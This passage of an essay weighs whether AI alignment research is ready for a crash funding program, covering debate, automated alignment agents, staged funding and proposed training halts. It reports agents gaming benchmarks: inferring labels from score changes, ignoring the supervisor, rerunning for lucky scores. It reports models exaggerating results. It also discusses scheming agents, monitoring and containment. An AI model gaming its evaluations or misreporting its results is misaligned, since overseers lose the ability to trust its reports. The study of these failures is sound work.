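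The evidence that effort brings progress is just as mixed. While Irving was at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes to study debate, one of the approaches Resolution is now pursuing. She had people stand in for AI systems and argue about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Her team kept finding and fixing loopholes until they found one they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could present a long, complicated argument with a flaw that the honest debater couldn't find, so the judge had no good reason to reject it.

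More staff would probably have closed the early loopholes sooner, but closing the last one required a new idea, and Irving says the field still has no good solution. He expects the same problem to threaten any method in which a powerful system explains itself to a weaker judge. The project progressed steadily and then stalled, so a rapid fall in misbehavior reported by a company may not continue. No one has published a good record of alignment results against spending, so funders can't tell whether progress has already stalled elsewhere.

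### Who would do the work?

Alignment research is no longer a tiny field. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse engineering neural networks, and its page on other interpretability research adds 30 to 60 more. That is a sizable community for one part of alignment, though small compared with the missile industry that Apollo drew on.

Experienced people are harder to find. Irving said that UK AISI could hire talented junior researchers much more easily than senior ones. Project Tailwind offers a bounty for founders, and Resolution is reluctant to take on people who need much mentoring, which suggests the same shortage. Irving thinks many safety researchers should leave the companies for governments, because the companies already have so many that each additional one adds less. These moves would not increase the total number of experienced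 researchers.

Fellowships can train junior researchers in a year or two, but senior ones take longer, and Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly to them. NASA could hire engineers whose rockets had flown, but an alignment researcher's best work may concern systems that don't exist yet, so a hiring committee has to judge it by reputation or argument. Part of the shortage of senior researchers therefore comes from the lack of a trustworthy way to test their work, which higher salaries won't fix.

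### Does the field have a paradigm?

Much of this evidence supports people who call alignment pre-paradigmatic. Researchers still argue about what "alignment" means, and no result has led most of them to work in the same way. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and his colleagues applied Kuhn's term to interpretability and noted that researchers had no shared sense of how to evaluate the work. By the end of 2026, two of the best-known teams had changed direction.

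However, the label doesn't describe research at the companies well. Their researchers share training methods, software and benchmarks, and can build directly on earlier papers. Irving attributes their confidence to decades of machine learning in which experiments have worked. He says they do hardly any theory, and he accepts that they may be right.

In Kuhn's terms, these researchers have borrowed a paradigm from machine learning, which gives them puzzles they can expect to solve. Irving and Yudkowsky doubt that the paradigm applies to systems more capable than people. Both sides could agree on every result so far and still disagree about this, so a new benchmark record rarely changes anyone's mind. An experiment that imitated the gap in ability between a superintelligence and its supervisors would be more useful, particularly if each side wrote down its prediction first.

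### Some parts are readier than others

The table gives separate marks to several parts of the field as of December 2026. They are judgments, like those in the earlier tables.

| Part of the field | Goal and test | Cause and effect | Working core | Separable tasks | Progress with effort | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing and monitoring today's systems | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Unclear | Partial |
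| Reducing known misbehavior in today's models | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Explaining neural networks in full | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear | Partial |
| Supervising systems more capable than people | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Basic theory of goals and agency | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Unclear | Weak |
| Aligning a superintelligence, taken as a whole | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Unclear | Partial |

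Containment scores best, partly because its test doesn't depend on a model's good behavior. People can play the part of a hostile model, or instruct a model to be hostile, and count how often the attacks get past the defenses. Much of the remaining work is ordinary computer security. The 2026 incidents involved internet connections that the tests didn't need, and UK AISI has since tightened its own systems. A large, urgent program could do more of this security work at every company and laboratory that tests dangerous models.

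Work on reducing known misbehavior is nearly as ready for more funding, but companies already have strong commercial reasons to pay for it. Public money would add more if it funded work that companies neglect, such as independent replication and measuring how test awareness changes models' behavior.

The last row looks more like the Human Brain Project than like Apollo. The bomb's designers had a sound theory, though they couldn't test it at small scale. The F-1's engineers lacked an adequate theory but had a good test. Researchers working on superintelligence have no theory they trust and no test they know would reveal a failure.

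Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore seems most justified for alignment work on superintelligence, while shortages of money, access and staff explain more of the trouble with current systems. A new idea about supervision could change the fourth row quickly. The first row could get worse, since Taylor and colleagues found monitoring becoming harder within months. A well-funded containment program would carry the risk Friederich and Dung describe if companies took its success as permission to build systems it could not contain.

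## Does automated research change when a field is ready?

In automated alignment research, AI systems do much of the work of proposing, testing and checking ideas. At the least, this could ease the field's shortage of experienced people. The systems might also supply the missing ideas about how to supervise systems more capable than people, which would matter far more to a crash program. Past programs could buy staff, factories and test firings but had no reliable way to buy ideas, so a program that could get ideas by paying for computing would be a new kind of crash program.

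### Buying ideas in mathematics

The best evidence that computing can produce ideas comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns tasks such as dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division can take too long, so programmers settle for an approximate one. The conjecture implies that, for many such tasks, doing slightly better than a standard approximation is essentially as hard as finding the best answer.

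The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by her husband, Aaronson, quotes her texts saying that the AI's version "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information redundantly enough that checking a few places can reveal errors. The new one was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that specialists already had. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and she still suspects that a more natural proof exists. People were still producing new ideas too. Three computer scientists racing to beat the rumored AI proof published a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

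Other results in the same release also went beyond routine work. OpenAI's model found a faster way to multiply matrices, using an approach unlike the one behind earlier records. It also settled a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

AI had not been this inventive a few months earlier. In May, after a model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new (Scientific American, *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). In August, his colleague Noam Brown said that a newer model "isn’t building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures" (The Algorithmic Bridge). By October, part of Bubeck's remark was out of date.

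In November, Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a well-known relative of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the two bounds, which differ in strength. Luck seems a less likely explanation now that two companies have produced such proofs.

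So spending on computing has produced conceptual progress, at least in mathematics, and has done so quickly, which matters for Soares's claim that theory is serial work. In his examples, though, someone had to work out what the basic questions were. The Unique Games Conjecture lacked a proof, but Subhash Khot had stated it exactly in 2002, and every specialist agreed on what would count as an answer. In Kuhn's terms, it was a very hard puzzle. The October results don't settle Brown's point about posing new conjectures, which is the one that bears on alignment.

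### Why a proof is easy to buy

A mathematician can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program then checks every step. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. Because checking is fast and takes very little computing power, an AI company can train a model on millions of attempts and reward it for the ones that pass.

A checker also lets researchers tolerate many failed attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9 percent. The paper estimates that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI paid about $1,000 to $11,000 per success, excluding the cost of developing the model. Without a checker, experts would have had to read thousands of plausible proofs to find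 the few hundred good ones. They still have to read many, because only 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

AI systems can also translate existing human proofs into Lean, a job that used to be slow. In 2012, a team finished formalizing one major part of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long proof, after six years of work. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported that this use of AI was changing the field.

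These translations needed few new ideas, so the bottleneck was engineering labor. They show how fast a large project can go when the tasks are separable and each finished piece can be checked on its own, which makes this kind of bottleneck very easy to deal with.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended, so a model could prove a slightly different theorem and Lean would accept the proof. Mathematicians can catch this by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Nobody has written a comparable statement of what it means for a superintelligence to be safe.

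### Agents that do alignment research

Two experiments from 2026 tested AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, on alignment problems. In both, researchers chose problems whose solutions could be scored.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. They measured the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80 percent if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75 percent with only the weak model's supervision, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

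Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and shared its findings on a forum. The agents did much better when each started from a different research direction. When they chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, which can cause parallel efforts to fail together.

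The best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on a much larger Anthropic model, using the company's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models.

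The agents cheated as well. On the mathematics questions, some noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could ignore the weak supervisor. On coding questions, they ran the programs to see which worked. Some changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to exploit but predicted none of these tricks. They concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

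Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built a test with stronger safeguards against cheating. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information, and assigned five agents to each for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour and receive a score from several benchmarks. It never saw the test questions, and a separate benchmark stayed hidden. A monitor read the code before each run.

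The best method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so the variety of tests mattered.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the people got one attempt each and the agents' winner was the best of about 150. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

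The agents didn't need many new ideas, though. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods followed an approach from an existing paper. The safeguards also had a gap, since scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases but each drop was small enough to pass the check for lost abilities. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. Another version of the paper has a narrower and better title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

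In a part of the study that came closer to the real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behavior. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The result is impressive for 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet had been optimizing for the same kind of audit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have no score to improve when nobody has a benchmark for a failure.

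### Where agents supplied few ideas

Results outside mathematics are less encouraging about AI's ability to invent. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two leading models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialized AI chips. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the paper's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying older techniques.

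Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models still fell short even though they had probably learned the paper's contents in training, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. Stronger models have come out since, and Owen and Bye stress how fast progress has been.

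A larger and looser experiment had similar results. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that the agents checked work reliably when they actually ran the code, but produced few new ideas.

These findings are hard to reconcile with a model that invents a new code for the Unique Games Conjecture. The speed and quality of feedback probably explain part of the difference. Lean rejects a false proof step at once, whereas a useless training method can look good by chance, and each attempt takes hours of computing. If so, agents should become inventive first in the parts of alignment where people can build fast, reliable tests.

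Agents may not be much help in building the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct research agents to create a benchmark, and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Current agents were also poor at finding where another agent had cheated.

### How honest research could mislead

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from UK AISI, makes the most detailed case against relying on automation. It argues that relying on automation could end in disaster even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work.

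One scenario for automated alignment research involves a series of agents, each more capable than the last. People and copies of the current agent study how to align the next one, with people doing less of the work at each stage. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, developers release the new agent, and it helps assess its successor. The assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research.

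Bowkis and colleagues worry that this program could fail by producing an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside cases where an agent sabotages the program, or where nobody finds a solution and everyone knows it.

Their argument starts from tasks that people judge badly. Some judgments, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, are easy even without an exact rule. Others are hard even for experts. Safety researchers can't release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, or small models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how far those results apply to the system they are worried about. Capability researchers seldom face this problem, because they can usually measure the result they want.

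If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the agents will learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the errors that remain will be the ones people miss. Agents may also make errors no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test for scheming. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Eventually the agents may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

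Even if every study is sound, people can combine them wrongly. Suppose a safe agent passes every test, a scheming agent has a one-in-four chance of passing each, and both kinds are equally likely before testing. If the tests are independent, an agent that passes ten has about a one-in-a-million chance of being a schemer. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests depend on a false assumption, and that a schemer would then pass them all. The chance that the agent is a schemer rises to about one in eleven, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would not reduce it. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

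Other sciences recover from errors like these. Physicists believed for decades that light traveled through an invisible ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. An alignment program might not have time to recover, because developers could release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can grade, such as predicting the results of alignment experiments, and hope the skill carries over to harder judgments. But they would need either a good theory of when skills carry over or the way to grade harder judgments that they already lacked. They could instead break a hard judgment into easier ones, as in debate. But some of those would still be difficult, and existing methods do not combine uncertain answers well when the answers depend on one another.

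They propose experiments to make progress on both. Researchers could give agents questions that experts can answer and other people can't, then see whether an AI system helps the non-experts judge the answers correctly. They could ask agents to continue research projects that people have finished but the agents haven't seen. They could also have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check.

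Bowkis and colleagues show how the program could go wrong but don't estimate how likely that is. Human alignment research has many of the same weaknesses. So far, the agents' work has been fairly easy to follow. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing methods themselves, but they expect the work to become harder to follow if developers reward agents only for results.

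### Theory and experiment as two filters

Geoffrey Irving is an author of the Bowkis paper, yet his own organization, Resolution, is betting on automation. Resolution accepts much of the paper's argument and is not confident that automation will work in time. Its founders think they can reduce the danger by combining theory with experiment. A false result is less likely to survive both kinds of check than just one.

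Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiment, because a proof gives an agent a clear test of success. An agent could prove that a training method leads to honest behavior in a simplified mathematical model, and other agents could then try the method on real systems. If the experiment failed, researchers would know the model had left out something important. Resolution's founders call a proof "worth a thousand experiments", but they admit their proofs will cover toy versions of the problem and will always need experimental support.

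Suppose agents propose 1,000 methods, and ten of them would work. A test passes all ten, but also 5 percent of the bad ones. About 60 methods pass, and roughly 50 of those are bad. With ten times as many agents, about 600 methods pass and the proportion of bad ones is the same. A second test with the same error rate but independent errors would cut the original 50 bad methods to two or three.

Resolution's plan is sound if the two filters fail for different reasons, but they might fail for the same one. If the theorists leave out the possibility that a model recognizes a test and changes its behavior, their proofs won't cover that failure, and the experiments may not detect it either. More theorems and experiments would then make everyone more confident but no more likely to be right. Mathematicians avoid this problem because their checker tests the claim itself, while both of Resolution's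 filters test a proxy for it.

The founders also say that research takes judgment about which theorems to prove, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They plan to rely on experienced people for this judgment while they gather data to teach it to models. Irving expects models to improve at such judgments within a few years, as companies find better training data. He regrets that nobody publishes a good measure of their progress. Wen and colleagues are less sure that judgment is so important. They suggest that trying many different ideas may work as well, which seems plausible when every idea is scored reliably.

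### What would still be scarce

Cheap research labor would change some of the six readiness signals much more than others.

| Signal | What automation could change |
|---|---|
| Agreed goal with a trustworthy test | Agents can write tests, but someone must judge whether the tests measure the right thing |
| Known cause and effect | Agents can run many more experiments and record predictions beforehand |
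| Working small-scale core | Agents can quickly improve methods that already work a little |
| Separable remaining tasks | Agents can divide up a large task list, but long experiments still take as long as they take |
| Progress that rises with effort | Funders can plot scores directly against spending on computing |
| Enough skilled people | Fewer people needed for well-defined work, but not for judging results |

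Automated research makes a trustworthy test the most important sign that a field is ready. Such a test already separated past successes from failures better than any other sign, and automation widens the gap between fields that have one and fields that don't. A field with a reliable test may now be ready for a large program even if it lacks a key idea, because agents can make thousands of attempts and people can keep the ones that work. By that standard, some famous math problems that would not have been ready in 2024 were ready in 2026. In a field with a poor test, the same spending would produce thousands of attempts that look successful but may not be. Agents that search harder are also more likely to find the test's flaws.

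A good test isn't enough to guarantee progress. Owen and Bye could measure success well enough to catch both models exaggerating, but neither model invented a good technique. A good test still helps because a funder who sees agents fail can stop paying, wait for better models and try again, whereas a funder relying on a misleading test may never learn that the research achieved nothing.

For alignment, this favors spending now on agents that work on known misbehavior in today's models, where Chen and colleagues had usable benchmarks. It gives much less reason to fund a vast amount of automated research on superintelligence. A funder could first run an experiment that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, in which one group of agents hides errors in a collection of alignment papers and the funder counts how many the reviewers find with AI help. If the reviewers miss half of them, a tenfold increase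 in research would mostly add undetected errors.

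## What can be done for a field that is not ready?

A funder who decides that a field isn't ready for a crash program can still help it in several ways. The right one depends on what the field lacks.

| Option | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Many small independent bets | Too many teams relying on one premise | The lack of a test that shows which bet worked |
| Staged funding | Uncertainty about whether the field is ready | Time lost between stages |
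| Program managers with wide powers | Cautious committees, and projects that nobody stops | Poor judgment by the manager |
| Focused research organizations | A missing tool that engineers could build | A missing idea |
| Training researchers | A shortage of skilled people | A deadline only a year or two away |
| Slowing the technology | Too little time | The research problem itself |

### Small grants before large ones

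Small bets suit a field that may be working from the wrong premise, like the ten teams in the earlier example. A funder can also start with small grants and make the next grant depend on the results.

Some of the best evidence on staging comes from small American energy companies. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied a Department of Energy program that ranks grant applicants. Companies just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, so any later difference between them probably comes from the money. Howell found that a first-stage grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. Winners also earned more revenue and patented more.

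The larger second-stage grants had almost no effect, according to her summary in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for one, and she found signs that the stronger companies were less likely to apply. So a second stage can deter the people it is meant to select. An alignment researcher facing a long review, for example, can take a job at an AI company instead. Funders can keep reviews short by choosing conditions that are easy to check, such as the genome project's price per base.

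### Managers who can stop a project

The US military's research agency, DARPA, leaves much of this judgment to individual program managers, who serve short terms. They choose the projects and can change or end them. The Department of Energy copied this model in 2009 when it set up ARPA-E, an agency for risky energy research.

Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, compared 25 startups that the agency funded in 2010 with more than 1,200 others of similar age. The funded companies filed patents at about twice the rate of similar startups, but they were no more likely to survive, go public or find a buyer. The sample may have been too small to reveal a real business advantage, and the agency's managers may have picked companies that were already more inventive.

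ARPA-E's managers also tended to fund proposals that expert reviewers disagreed about, and Goldstein and Kearney found no significant loss in short-term performance. Funding such proposals is useful in a field without a paradigm, where averaging reviewers' scores would favor proposals that nobody objects to. But Goldstein said in a University of Cambridge announcement that there was no evidence that ARPA-E's model would work well for funding science in general.

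Britain's version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has already used the power to stop a project in AI safety. Its Safeguarded AI program aims to build AI systems with safety guarantees that people can verify mathematically. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a plan to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write proposals, then give £18 million to one nonprofit. Program director David Dalrymple canceled the award shortly before the proposals were due. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, so many of the capabilities he wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. He redirected the effort to tools for mathematically checking software and other systems.

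Dalrymple already thought he would probably reject every team, but the option of stopping didn't occur to him until a colleague suggested it. Other funders could make stopping easier by setting a date in advance when someone must argue for continuing.

### One missing tool at a time

Some tools require too much engineering for a university laboratory and are too unprofitable for a company to build. A focused research organization is a nonprofit startup that builds one such tool, typically with 10 to 30 staff and $20 million to $50 million over three to seven years. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to launch these organizations.

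*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these organizations has increased the number of protein samples researchers can analyze together more than 27-fold. Another develops the proof checker Lean. Marblestone and Gamick are judging their own work, but anyone can see how widely mathematicians use Lean. Lean was about ten years old when it got its own organization, so the money improved a core that already worked.

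The founders had more trouble with milestones. They first copied DARPA's practice of setting specific numerical targets, but found that nobody could forecast the right ones years ahead. Now each team keeps a fixed long-term goal, revises its near-term goals several times a year, and sets points at which it may abandon the project. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps of this kind. At the usual price of a project, filling all of them would cost $2 billion to $10 billion.

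In alignment, such a team could build shared tools for measuring how a model's behavior changes when it detects signs of a test. It would help much less with the loophole that stopped the debate experiments at OpenAI, because nobody could tell thirty engineers what to build to fix it.

### What to do early

Training takes longer to produce results, so it has to start early. Ord argued this in his 2014 essay, where he also warned against doing specific research too early. He named three kinds of work that benefit from starting early. Course setting means finding a better direction and changing to it. Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills or making an organization work better. Growth means attracting people and money, and he thought an hour spent on it could produce a hundred hours of work later.

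These are guesses, and he gives no measured results for training programs. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Trainees also need jobs, which some young biologists struggled to find after the NIH's budget doubled.

Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or helps to attract people. He later added an argument from the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt that early research is a hedge against the danger coming sooner than expected. If it does, fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each hour of early research will have mattered more.

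When Ord wrote, the median expert forecast for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers alone. He recommended putting more effort into course setting, training and growth over the next decade, and more into specific research after that. That decade is over, and in 2026 Ord's own median estimate for dangerous AI was only 12 years away. By his reasoning, specific research should now get a larger share, though his range of dates is wide enough to justify training people too.

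### How fast should a funder spend?

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate the best rate of spending. Their model has one funder, who controls all the money for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion. Each year the funder can pay for research, buy influence over how companies develop AI, or save. Savings earn a return, each extra dollar spent in a given year achieves less than the one before, and influence gets more expensive as competitors arrive. The funder doesn't know when AGI will come.

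The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. The first preparations barely help, the next ones help a lot, and the last ones add little. With their best guesses for everything else, Cook and Corlouer got roughly these average spending rates for 2022 to 2030:

| Median date for AGI | If safety is easy | If safety is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% of capital a year | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 8% |
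| 2050 | 15% | 5% |

Actual spending at the time was at most 3 percent. Greater difficulty raises the best spending rate if AGI is near and lowers it if AGI is far away. A funder with decades can save until it can afford the steep part of the curve, while one with only a few years has to try to reach it now. This somewhat supports scaling up an unready field when the deadline is close.

The model has serious limits. It represents other people's research crudely and assumes that the returns to spending never change. Faster spending also comes out better in the model when research is highly serial, a result that Cook and Corlouer found surprising and left for later work. And because money always buys some research in the model, it can't represent a field that can't progress without one missing idea. Actual funding was also less dependable than in the model. The FTX Foundation, which they named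 as a major funder, collapsed with its parent company within weeks.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates the value of better forecasts. A funder nearly certain of a medium timeline would do 40 percent better by switching to a short one, if the short one was correct, and changing its spending to match. The opposite correction was worth only 20 percent, so in this model it is worse to think you have too much time than too little. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which donors can change their spending only once every ten years, to keep the calculation manageable, and a whole crash program could begin and end between two of those decisions.

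### Test first, or start now?

Consider a program that costs $10 billion. It returns $100 billion if the field is ready, which is 30 percent likely, and nothing otherwise. Starting now is worth

0.3 × 100 − 10 = $20 billion.

Now suppose a $0.5 billion pilot can judge readiness correctly 90 percent of the time, whether or not the field is ready. It correctly reports a ready field with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and wrongly approves an unready one with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The funder therefore pays for the full program 34 percent of the time, and the pilot route is worth

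0.27 × 100 − 0.34 × 10 − 0.5 = $23.1 billion.

The pilot adds about $3 billion, mostly by preventing failed programs. But if the delay halves the return, the pilot route is worth only 0.27 × 50 − 3.4 − 0.5 = $9.6 billion, and starting now is much better. The pilot is a mistake if the delay reduces the return by more than about 12 percent.

A funder can often avoid this choice by starting the program and the pilot together. Suppose the program has spent $2 billion by the time the pilot reports, and the funder stops if the news is bad. Nothing is delayed, and the plan is worth

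0.27 × 100 − 2 − 0.34 × 8 − 0.5 = $21.8 billion.

Starting with a pilot is better than starting without one, and it is close to what the Army did with its plutonium plant. But it works only if the funder is willing to stop. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the same point about safety tests, which are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

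Even if it causes no delay, a pilot has to be right about 81 percent of the time to beat starting at once. That accuracy would be hard to reach for alignment as a whole, which still lacks an agreed goal. If the chance that the field is ready is 5 percent instead of 30, starting now loses $5 billion on average, while the pilot that is right 90 percent of the time is still worth $2.6 billion without a delay and about $0.4 billion with one. A deadline can justify scaling up a field judged unready, but only if there is a fair chance that the judgment is wrong.

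### What a premature program can damage

The example also assumes that a failed program loses only its budget. Suppose failure does a further $*H* billion of damage. Starting now is then worth 20 − 0.7*H*, and the slow pilot route is worth 9.6 − 0.07*H*. The slow pilot is better when *H* is above about 16.5, even though it halves the return.

A large program can damage a field by locking it into the program's methods, because the people it trains later review grants and teach students. Japan's computer institute, for example, never gave up logic programming. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams could set aside their goal of a full explanation because each was one team with other useful work to do. Setting that goal aside would have been much harder if a government had promised the explanation to voters and hired 3,000 people to produce it.

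Large programs can also discourage dissent, because the people best placed to criticize them often depend on them for money or data. The neuroscientists who objected to the Human Brain Project had to threaten a boycott to get a review. Mohsin observes that programs that punish failure will get cautious science, however bold their original mandate. One protection is to give some of the money to people the director can't overrule. Uranium enrichment by thermal diffusion survived this way, because the Navy funded it.

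A premature program may also reduce public trust. Bostrom worries that if early calls for an AI pause are not followed by a catastrophe, people may stop listening to those who warned of one, and refuse to pause later when it would help. A failed alignment program with a well-known deadline could similarly make it harder to get more funding. This isn't inevitable, since Congress kept funding cancer research for decades after the promised cure failed to appear.

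### Moving the deadline

The pilot in the example was a bad choice only because waiting would do so much harm. In alignment, that harm depends on how fast AI companies build more capable systems, so some people want governments to stop the companies from building them until alignment research is ready.

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They expect the halt to last decades if necessary, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They also think it has to be global. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and if both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of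 years.

The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many operations. Anyone with more than 16 top-grade AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

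The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting such research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. After ten years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1/59,000 as many, and inspectors could no longer find the computers capable of training it.

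Governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and agreed on which methods would work for a superintelligence. Both conditions are demanding versions of the readiness signals, and researchers would have to meet them without training larger models.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium could be in countries' own interest, contrary to critics who say each country would do better by cheating. But an agreement may not last. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, countries will cooperate only while the monitoring needed to deter a secret project costs less than they gain from the deal. In its worked example, growth in computing makes monitoring so expensive that voluntary cooperation ends after about 19 months, much too soon for a field that needs decades of serial work.

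Bostrom objects that people also die during the wait, about 170,000 a day, and he thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 percent.

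This figure depends on counting only people alive today and comparing a launch now with no launch ever. Bostrom found in earlier work that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count. When he lets the launch date vary, long waits make sense only if the risk is very high and safety research is progressing slowly but steadily. If the research is making no progress, waiting gains little, so a halt needs a plan for finding the missing ideas.

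He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt their armies, build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or never end it. If hardware kept improving, AI could advance suddenly once the pause ended. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of authoritarian abuse but think an uncontrolled race is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands.

The deepest disagreement is about when to stop. Bostrom would move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers would then have the system itself to test. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a system, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and a finished one is much harder to control. Bostrom's timing is better for research that requires experiments on powerful models, but an earlier halt is better for theory that doesn't,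 and far safer if the system could escape during testing.

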